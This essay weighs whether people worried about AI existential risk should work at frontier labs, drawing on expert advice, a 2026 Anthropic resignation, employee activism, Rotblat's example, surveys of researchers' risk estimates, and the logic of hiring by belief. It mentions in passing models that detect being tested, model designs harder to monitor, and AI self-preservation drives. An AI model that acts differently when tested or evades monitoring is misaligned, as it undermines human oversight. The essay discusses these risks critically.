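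Some employees are much harder to replace than others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 blog post, good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to leave. These researchers can't honestly say that resigning would change nothing. An ordinary engineer can, but that engineer's threat to resign would give the company little reason to negotiate. Employees who defend staying by saying both that they are easy to replace and that they can slow the company down are usually wrong about one of the two. The reader's version avoids this problem by treating the employee as replaceable at programming but not at caring, so it depends on how much one caring employee can do.

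### Eleven anonymous answers

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* shows how much people who take the risk seriously disagree about this. The nonprofit, which advises people on careers that do good, asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. They seem to have written around the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, so their remarks on the state of the field are out of date.

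One expert saw no plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world and told readers to make sure their work did not contribute to that outcome, "or don't work". The same expert still allowed jobs at companies that stay behind the frontier and keep their research secret. Another expert's rule was "don't advance capabilities; and if you have to, make sure it's done in private".

The most permissive answer came from an expert who thought that capabilities work at a large laboratory was probably good on balance if the employee helped rival laboratories trust one another. The expert suggested that a useful employee would, without deceiving anyone, lower by 1 per cent one laboratory's estimate of the chance that another would betray it after building transformative AI first. A tenth of that might be too little to justify the job. The expert advised people who could not judge their own effect to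 stay out of capabilities research altogether, which probably applies to most applicants, since such an effect seems hard to measure.

Others said the answer depended on the task. One was wary of work on the bottlenecks to AGI, such as training large models more efficiently, but told students not to worry, because the vast majority of their projects matter very little. Another thought that raising money or creating hype for a laboratory was probably worse than engineering, which at least teaches skills that safety projects need.

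They also disagreed about how much one person adds. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and one expert calculated that an extra person would enlarge the field by less than 0.02 per cent. Another wrote that individual top researchers produce large amounts of progress on their own, and that each one who chooses safety over capabilities both slows capabilities research and speeds up safety research. If progress is that concentrated, the average is a poor guide to how much the people laboratories most want to hire would add.

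Several of the more permissive experts warned that working at an AI laboratory can change a person's views about the risk. One had noticed that people at these laboratories tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that this was largely due to motivated reasoning and conformity. Another imagined someone who joins to learn, makes friends with AI researchers, and ends up saying that the risk is overblown without having heard any argument that would have convinced them at the start. The experts recommended keeping some friends who worry about the risk, spending part of a career elsewhere, and not depending on the salary. One suggested spending at least 95 per cent of working time on doing the job well and the rest on watching and questioning the company, because criticism is taken more seriously when it comes from a high performer.

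### Whether safety research at a laboratory does harm

Some people who fear the risk take only safety jobs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for a report on power-seeking AI, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. The argument for safety work at a frontier laboratory is that some dangers appear only in the most capable models. For example, a model has to be fairly capable before it can detect that someone is testing it, so researchers limited to weaker models will learn little about how models behave when they detect a test.

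One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted granted part of this and replied with illustrative figures. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and disaster comes five years after the first AGI. Researchers can do half the work in those five years. The other half takes ten years at the slower rate, so they have to start at least ten years before AGI arrives. Capabilities work that brings AGI forward by a year uses up one of those ten years. The argument assumes that some problems take this long however many people work on them. People who expect alignment to be mostly a matter of testing and fixing models doubt that such problems exist.

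Some critics go further and argue that safety research at laboratories does net harm. Making a model obey its users also makes it easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano worked on for the sake of safety, helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success intensified the race. One of the eleven experts, who generally favoured working inside AI organisations, warned that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of a worse problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Critics add that a visible safety team attracts idealistic recruits and helps a company persuade governments that it doesn't need stricter rules.

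Defenders of these teams reply that capabilities researchers take safety more seriously if they spend time with someone who worries about it, and that safety staff can leave a record of internal concerns for later investigators. This reply seems right but incomplete. The charge of net harm is strong against research that mainly makes a product better behaved, but much weaker against a team that looks for deception in models and publishes its findings. A team that can stop a release is also easier to defend than one that can only advise.

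### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. This was capabilities research, so the moral claim that those who fear the risk should not build AI applied to him directly.

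Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but raced anyway because "they believe no one else will act responsibly". This applies the argument about the next person to take the job to a whole company, and a rival laboratory can use it too. Coxon called entering the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

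He did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected competition to lead to such compromises in future, because people who have to race "have to cut corners". He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He was worried about systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

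Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, saw this exchange as a sign of a trap, not hypocrisy, since nobody involved thinks they can stop alone without giving the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger works on alignment, whereas Coxon had worked on capabilities, so someone who accepts the moral claim might still ask only Coxon to leave.

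Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" and explained that he liked money. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The episode was embarrassing, but it does not affect whether he was right to resign.

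Coxon called for more coordination between companies and suggested that even a temporary pause on improving capabilities might be necessary. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are ...". On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon was outside its headquarters, where protesters were demanding a ban on models that can build their own successors. He said he would ideally do safety research, but there was too little time for it and only political action would slow the companies down.

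*顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (经叔, 2026) summarises interviews that New York Magazine published in October with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All eight knew about the danger when they joined, and some joined because of it. They later lost trust in the companies. Employees described leaders who listened carefully, promised change and then did nothing. Some of the eight left for other reasons, such as opposition to military contracts, so people who resign from AI companies do not always do so over the risk of extinction.

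### Staying and objecting

In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and stayed in their jobs. They asked for controls on the pace of AI development, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, so each signature is weaker evidence of conviction than Coxon's departure. But a company can't easily dismiss the concerns of 1,100 people as a personal crisis, as it might with one employee, and it has to keep working with those who signed. Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title, though outsiders can't tell how much his staff influenced him. By early October, Curi (2026) had described elite researchers as leaders of a rebellion at their own companies in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*.

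Organised employees could also reduce the pressure to race. Astral Codex Ten imagines OpenAI's leaders ordering a model design that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's employees could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company built it. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would have to fear that the other would get there first. Astral Codex Ten admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead and that some such deals may be on the edge of the law. There may be little time to arrange them, because AI could start making the researchers obsolete as soon as next year.

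In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants staff to object loudly inside their companies and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He thinks this works partly because companies fear that employees will come to see their own company as the bad guy, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. If so, objectors who stay have influence partly because others leave, since managers would have no reason to fear departures if nobody ever quit.

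*Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns people considering jobs at AI laboratories that the plan of staying to sound the alarm has weaknesses. Laboratories worry about leaks and are likely to reserve the most important information for senior researchers, especially as the stakes rise. Some people already inside say privately that they would blow the whistle on an imminent danger, and a new recruit is unlikely to see more than they do. A whistleblower also gets only one chance and needs clear evidence. People who object may also lose their jobs. Astral Codex Ten suspects that OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers to make a point about leaks, though the company gave a different reason.

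### Joseph Rotblat

People who want researchers to quit often mention Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. He explained his reasons in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). He joined the project at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he believed only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he left within weeks. He later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

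Rotblat's example shows that a scientist can leave such a project and do a great deal of good afterwards. But he left because he thought the race was over. While he believed Germany was working on a bomb, he helped to build an Allied one, although the idea troubled him. An Anthropic employee who thinks that less careful rivals are close behind is in Rotblat's position at the start of 1944, and could cite him as a reason to stay. Coxon is closer to Rotblat when he left, since he told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

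Rotblat's colleagues also couldn't follow his example at the time, because security officials had asked him not to tell them why he was leaving, and he agreed. The project tested its first bomb about seven months later. Rotblat feared what governments would do with a weapon that worked as intended, whereas Coxon fears a system that its designers can't control. A physicist could build the bomb and hope that governments would never use it, but that kind of hope is little comfort if building the AI system itself causes the disaster.

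### Who is left

Rotblat was one man among thousands, and his leaving did not noticeably change the opinions of the people around him. If many worried people resign from the same laboratory, however, the mix of opinion there does change. In a hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 employees, 400 worry about existential risk, and half of those 400 resign. The company replaces them from a pool of applicants in which 20 per cent worry, so 40 of the 200 newcomers are worried. The laboratory then has 240 worried employees, down from 40 per cent of the staff to 24 per cent.

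The share would fall almost as far, to 25 per cent, if the company could not find any replacements, because 200 of the remaining 800 employees would be worried. Replacements restore the company's speed, so resignations by people who are hard to replace at least slow the work down.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the worried employees were achieving. If managers give way to any petition signed by a third of the staff, worried employees can no longer win one when their share of the staff falls from 40 to 24 per cent. The fall makes very little difference if managers ignore all petitions.

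A public resignation can also persuade people. In the same invented example, one in five replacements worries, so each departure leaves the laboratory with an average of 0.8 fewer worried employees. A resignation that convinces one colleague offsets that loss, and Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. To offset all 200 departures, the resignations would have to convince 160 of the 760 employees who don't worry, or about one in five. They might do so if all 200 people walked out on the same day with a joint statement, but almost certainly not if they left one at a time over three years and told their colleagues they wanted a change.

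The selection effect therefore outweighs the signal when people leave quietly, when the company can easily replace them, and when its managers had been listening to them. The signal matters more when the first few people leave publicly, or when those who stay have no influence. The signal also weakens with repetition, since newspapers will give the fiftieth resignation much less space than the first, while each one still reduces the number of worried employees at the company by 0.8. This calculation leaves out voters and legislators, whom a resignation may also persuade. A person who thinks only governments can slow the companies down, as Coxon does, will give them the most weight.

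If the experts were right that the job changes people, the share of worried employees could shrink even if nobody resigned. If a tenth of the worried employees stopped worrying each year, the original 400 would fall to about 236 after five years, slightly fewer than after the 200 resignations.

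## What surveys show about expertise and worry

Several surveys have asked AI researchers how much they worry about existential risk. Both sides of the debate think that expertise favours them. Krueger suspected that colleagues who dismissed the risk had never read the arguments, while LeCun considers Amodei's warnings deluded. If either is right about the field as a whole, worry should rise or fall with expertise. In the surveys, the direction depends on the kind of expertise. Researchers who know the AI safety literature worry somewhat more than those who don't, while forecasters with good records have tended to worry less than specialists. It is still unknown whether better engineers worry more or less.

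### Severin Field's 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. They reported how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short text, and rated the statements again.

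The statements came from interviews that Vael Gates began in March 2022 with around 100 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their views. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the objections, and reworded the nine most common as statements. Gates also noticed that machine-learning researchers preferred technical texts by their colleagues to philosophical ones, so some may have ignored the early writing on AI risk because of its style.

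The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement before the reading, and the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
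| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
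| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 42 per cent agreed with the first statement and 77 per cent with the last, at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both. These people may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen. An interviewer who asked them only about AGI would think they dismissed catastrophic risk, although they agree that researchers should be concerned about it. At most 23 per cent of the sample rejected the last statement, and that figure includes anyone who was neutral.

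Safety researchers also leaned towards thinking that existing methods can produce AGI, while academics and industry staff leaned towards doubting it. Someone who thinks AGI is a long way off may worry little about it without underestimating how dangerous it would be.

Field found that the answers form two clusters. In one, which Field calls the "controllable tool" view, people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off, and to want AGI sooner. In the other, the "uncontrollable agent" view, people who believed that AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to believe that researchers should be concerned. Field linked two beliefs if the correlation between them was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. The clusters therefore show which opinions tend to go together, but the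 respondents may not split into two camps, since plenty of them could hold some opinions from each.

### Familiarity with safety research

The least worried respondents were the least familiar with the safety concepts. One was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew it at least fairly well, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Another was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the people who knew it, 29 per cent expected future AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

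Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21 per cent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16 per cent who knew a little. So at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and probably many more. The gap in knowledge is real but smaller than the abstract suggests.

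Respondents who knew of instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but this link is also weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

Very few safety researchers took part, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was working. Field puts them at 9 per cent of the sample, which would be ten people out of 111. But the career percentages fit eight safety researchers among the 86 people who answered the career question, and the averages in the table fit only seven. Their average of 1.29 is too low for any of the seven to have agreed that we can always turn AIs off.

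The seven safety researchers could account for part of the difference over the off switch. Roughly 25 respondents knew scalable oversight, so the 15 per cent who agreed were about four people. If all seven safety researchers were among the 25, then four of the other 18 agreed, or 22 per cent, which is still well below 41 per cent. But with numbers this small, two more people agreeing would have raised that figure to 33 per cent.

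Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. This would support Krueger, but worry could also lead to reading, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. People may also know the vocabulary because of whom they associate with. One of the four safety terms was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. A person could understand the case for existential risk thoroughly without having come across the phrase.

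The reading was a small experiment on this question. Each participant was randomly given one of four texts: Russell on alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants liked Russell's text best. Worry rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of studying the subject properly. Some objections were also about evidence, and learning more vocabulary would not settle those. For example, one participant complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph".

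The most worried respondents knew the machine-learning concepts slightly less well. The way Field recruited participants could produce this pattern even if skill and worry were unrelated, because most respondents qualified by publishing machine-learning papers, while most of the safety researchers came through the fellowship. LeCun's supporters might still take the pattern as evidence that fear comes from technical ignorance.

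Suppose there are 200 skilled people and 200 unskilled people, and half of each group is worried. A survey reaches all the skilled people through their papers and all the worried people through a fellowship, so it misses only the 100 who are unskilled and unworried. Everyone unworried in the survey is skilled, but only half of the worried people are. This selection effect would be much smaller in Field's sample, because so few people came through the fellowship, but the difference Field found was also small.

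The concepts are also a poor test of skill. They included Markov random fields, a family of statistical models that many people who train language models never need and that 44 per cent of the academics barely knew. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to answer the survey. With a response rate of about 10 per cent, that could affect the results considerably.

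### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed far more people. According to its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, it has questioned authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times: 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. It published the latest answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face and the laboratories' calls for a slower pace.

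The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer in the latest round was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

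The median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. Many respondents were already at 10 per cent or above in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent of that year's respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

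A respondent can put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and still care more about something else. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of respondents to the latest survey thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Clegg's preference for present problems is evidently common.

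The respondents also disagreed about what to do. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. But 72 per cent wanted more safety research.

AI Impacts also asked in 2023 how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. For those who had thought about it very little or a little, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025. People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is consistent with Field's survey, and the influence could again run in either direction.

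Grace uses this result to show that a few strongly motivated people did not produce the headline figure. She is right, but the result also makes the figure less impressive as expert opinion. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everybody else, everyone may be reporting a general impression of AI rather than a conclusion they have worked out.

### Who answers, and what they mean

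In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took a doomer's perspective, and that some required him to assume people will build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. This is a fair complaint about some of the questions, but the one on extinction asks only about "future AI advances", so someone who thinks such a machine is impossible can answer zero.

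Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without giving any mechanism. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruists. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please donors, and that she spends much of the money on paying respondents to make the sample more representative. Her invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so very few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

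Dietterich's refusal shows that some sceptics decline to take part because of their opinions, and Grace accepts this. She thinks few do, but she has little evidence. When she gave people who declined the 2024 survey a way to say why, only 12 replied, and two of them cited such reasons.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, worried instead that junior people might be over-represented among respondents. She ignored the invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers, and she guessed that busy senior people would often do the same. A reader commenting on an AI Impacts blog post said the largest differences in response rates, such as those between junior and senior authors or between academia and industry, were about a factor of 1.5.

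A difference of that size would not change the result much. Suppose half the people invited are junior, and juniors answer 1.5 times as often as seniors, so that they make up 60 per cent of respondents. If 60 per cent of juniors and 40 per cent of seniors think the chance of disaster is at least 10 per cent, the survey would report that 52 per cent hold this view, when the true share is 50 per cent. Mitchell may still be right that senior researchers bring more wisdom to the question, but she offered no evidence that they worry less.

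The percentages are harder to interpret. In another study, by Karger and colleagues, people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001 per cent would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that nobody has yet repeated the result. Her first point is persuasive, but it doesn't show which way of asking gets closer to what people believe. Ng's one in 10 million and the surveys' 5 or 10 per cent may differ partly because people gave their answers in different forms.

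The respondents also contradict themselves about timing. In the latest round, their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that they could take over every occupation by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. Grace and colleagues warn that experts in AI research may not be skilled at forecasting.

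Staff at frontier laboratories are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds people to survey. This is the most serious gap for a dispute about who should work at those laboratories. Some experts told 80,000 Hours that laboratory staff tend to become more relaxed about alignment, but more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July letter on pacing. It is unclear whether a better sample would raise or lower the median.

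### Other recent polls

Cybernews, a media outlet, ran a newer and much smaller poll of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the autumn's warnings had begun. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. A little over half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so many researchers still have the same reason for calm as Field's academics.

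Other studies report high risk estimates that are easy to confuse with p(doom). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars. A year of severe cybercrime might qualify, so someone could agree with the panel and still consider human extinction from AI absurd.

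### Specialists, superforecasters and the public

AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. The experts may understand the technology better, but they also chose to work on it, and many earn their living from it.

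Audiences that choose to hear about AI risk are more worried still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard in which attendees, before the event started, gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent to extinction or severe disempowerment. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 16.2 per cent in answer to a nearly identical question. The gap is probably due more to who attends such events than to the audience's lack of training.

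Superforecasters are a more interesting comparison because they are known for accurate forecasts, although over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament the institute ran for superforecasters and specialists in several global dangers from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The AI specialists' median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 12 per cent, and the superforecasters' was about 2 per cent. The organisers hoped that discussion and cash prizes would bring the two groups' estimates closer, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not converge.

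Either the specialists or the superforecasters might have had the better judgement. Specialists know more about the subject, but many people study AI risk because they were already afraid of it. Superforecasters lack that bias, but none of them has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with a small project that paired 11 sceptics with 11 worried participants to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so the project can't show how common either opinion is. But it would be odd to say that nine people with unusually accurate forecasting records can't weigh evidence. Anyone who argues that dismissing the risk shows poor judgement has to account for them, at least if the superforecasters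 had good reasons for their low estimates in 2023.

Those figures predate the spring of 2026, when the institute again asked experts, superforecasters and the public about an AI catastrophe on this scale, as part of the survey it describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A September Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr published in Greek, concluded from such forecasts that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the chance that it will is still worryingly high.

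In at least one forecast, superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. The institute asked when a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A superforecaster who shares this forecast and still gives a low probability of catastrophe needs a reason other than slow progress on such tasks, such as confidence that people will keep control of the systems.

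### Technical skill and judgement of danger

Everyone in the AI Impacts sample had published in one of six respected venues, and they split almost evenly between those who put the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent or more and those who put it lower. High and low estimates are both common among people who can do publishable AI research, so an employer who treats either as a sign of technical incompetence would misjudge many of them.

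Within that group, the best researchers might still worry more or less than those who barely meet the minimum standard of having published a paper. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are too few to settle this. Someone would have to measure researchers' ability separately, for instance by having judges rate their work without knowing their names or opinions, and then compare the ratings with the researchers' estimates of the risk.

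Even that would measure the wrong thing for a safety job. Yudkowsky, Krueger and the critics of worried evaluators are all arguing about how well people judge danger, which the surveys did not test. Field came closest by asking about safety concepts, but a person can define scalable oversight and still miss a hole in a sandbox. A more useful study would ask several hundred researchers to find the flaw in a safety report, as an employer might ask applicants to do, and would ask for their p(doom) only afterwards, so that the question doesn't make them wary.

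## How much one opinion reveals about a researcher

An applicant who finds the flaw in a safety report gives an employer direct evidence of good judgement, while the applicant's opinion on existential risk is only indirect evidence. Its strength depends on how common the opinion is among people who judge hazards well, compared with people who judge them badly. Nobody has measured either rate, so the calculations below use invented numbers to show what the inference depends on.

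### From a dismissal to a verdict on the person

Suppose an interviewer meets 200 applicants, of whom 100 judge hazards well and 100 judge them badly. Before asking any questions, the interviewer should give each applicant a 50 per cent chance of being a good judge. Suppose also that existential risk from AI is large enough to need attention from the people who build AI, but the evidence is hard to interpret, so 30 of the good judges and 60 of the bad ones dismiss the risk. Of the 90 applicants who dismiss it, 30 are good judges, so a dismissal should lower the interviewer's estimate of the chance that an applicant is a good judge from 50 to 33 per cent.

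If the risk is small, 60 good judges and 30 poor ones might dismiss it. A dismissal would then raise the chance that a researcher is a good judge to 67 per cent.

The interviewer doesn't know how large the risk is. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that it is serious should weight the 33 per cent by 0.7 and the 67 per cent by 0.3, which gives 43 per cent. A weighted average works here because 90 of the 200 applicants dismiss the risk in either case. So an interviewer who is fairly confident of the danger learns very little from a dismissal. One who is 90 per cent sure should go down to 37 per cent, and one with no idea whether the risk is serious should stay at 50.

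A defender of belief tests could object that these rates are too favourable to people who dismiss the risk. Suppose only 10 of the 100 good judges would dismiss a serious risk, while 60 of the 100 poor ones would, and the rates again reverse if the risk is small. Someone certain that the risk is serious should then put the chance that a dismissive researcher is a good judge at only 14 per cent. But someone 70 per cent sure should put it at 36 per cent, because there is still a 30 per cent chance that the risk is small and dismissing it is a sign of good judgement.

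The test is therefore only as strong as the interviewer's confidence about the risk itself. Philip Kitcher calls this kind of assessment "direct calibration", as Goldman (2001) explains in *Experts*: a scientist uses their own opinions about a subject to decide how much authority another scientist deserves. This works well on settled questions such as evolution, which is why Yudkowsky's creationist revealed a good deal about himself. Suppose applicants are evenly split between good and poor judges, and 2 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the poor ones make a known error. An applicant who makes it then has only a 9 per cent chance of being a good judge.

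The same reasoning applies to people who worry. In the first example, 70 good judges and 40 poor ones take the risk seriously if it is serious, while 40 good judges and 70 poor ones do so if it is small. A sceptical interviewer who is 70 per cent sure that the risk is small should therefore lower the chance that a worried applicant is a good judge from 50 to about 45 per cent, which is a poor reason to reject anybody.

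A lab that hires people for their views on existential risk can also come to overestimate how much those views reveal. Its interviewers will hear the same opinion from all their colleagues and may become surer of it. If they do, they will read more into an applicant's dismissal of the risk, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

### Asking for the reason

An interviewer can learn more by asking why someone dismisses the risk. If the risk is serious, suppose 25 of the 30 good judges who dismiss it can explain where they think the argument for it fails, and the other 5 have never looked at the argument. Of the 60 poor judges who dismiss it, suppose 20 can explain and 40 have never looked. If the risk is small, suppose 50 of the 60 good judges who dismiss it can explain why, and 10 of the 30 poor ones can. The table gives the resulting chance that the applicant is a good judge.

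| What the interviewer learns | If the risk is serious | If the risk is small | For someone 70% sure it is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant dismisses the risk | 33% | 67% | 43% |
| The applicant dismisses it and can explain why | 56% | 83% | 66% |
| The applicant dismisses it and has never looked | 11% | 33% | 16% |

With these numbers, an interviewer should think better of an applicant who explains a dismissal of the risk well, and worse of one who has never looked into it, whether the risk is serious or small. Two interviewers who disagree completely about AI can therefore agree about the applicant. This assumes that good judges are more likely than poor ones to have a considered reason, which seems plausible. The result would be less reliable if applicants learned to recite a reason, so the interviewer would need to question them about it.

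A researcher's reason for doubting existential risk also matters. Someone who thinks AGI is far off has made a forecast about the pace of research, but someone who thinks people can always switch a system off has made a claim about containment and would be a worrying choice to design a sandbox.

Better evidence can also make the opinion nearly irrelevant. Suppose 80 per cent of good judges find a flaw planted in a safety report, but only 20 per cent of poor ones do. Finding it raises the probability that an applicant is a good judge from 50 to 80 per cent. If the applicant then dismisses existential risk, an interviewer who is 70 per cent sure of the danger should lower that probability only to 75 per cent, provided that the opinion and the test result are related only through the applicant's judgement.

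### When a hunch deserves trust

So far the calculation has treated good judgement as a single quality, but a person can have it in one task and lack it in another. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under time pressure. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions: the situation has to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person has to have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

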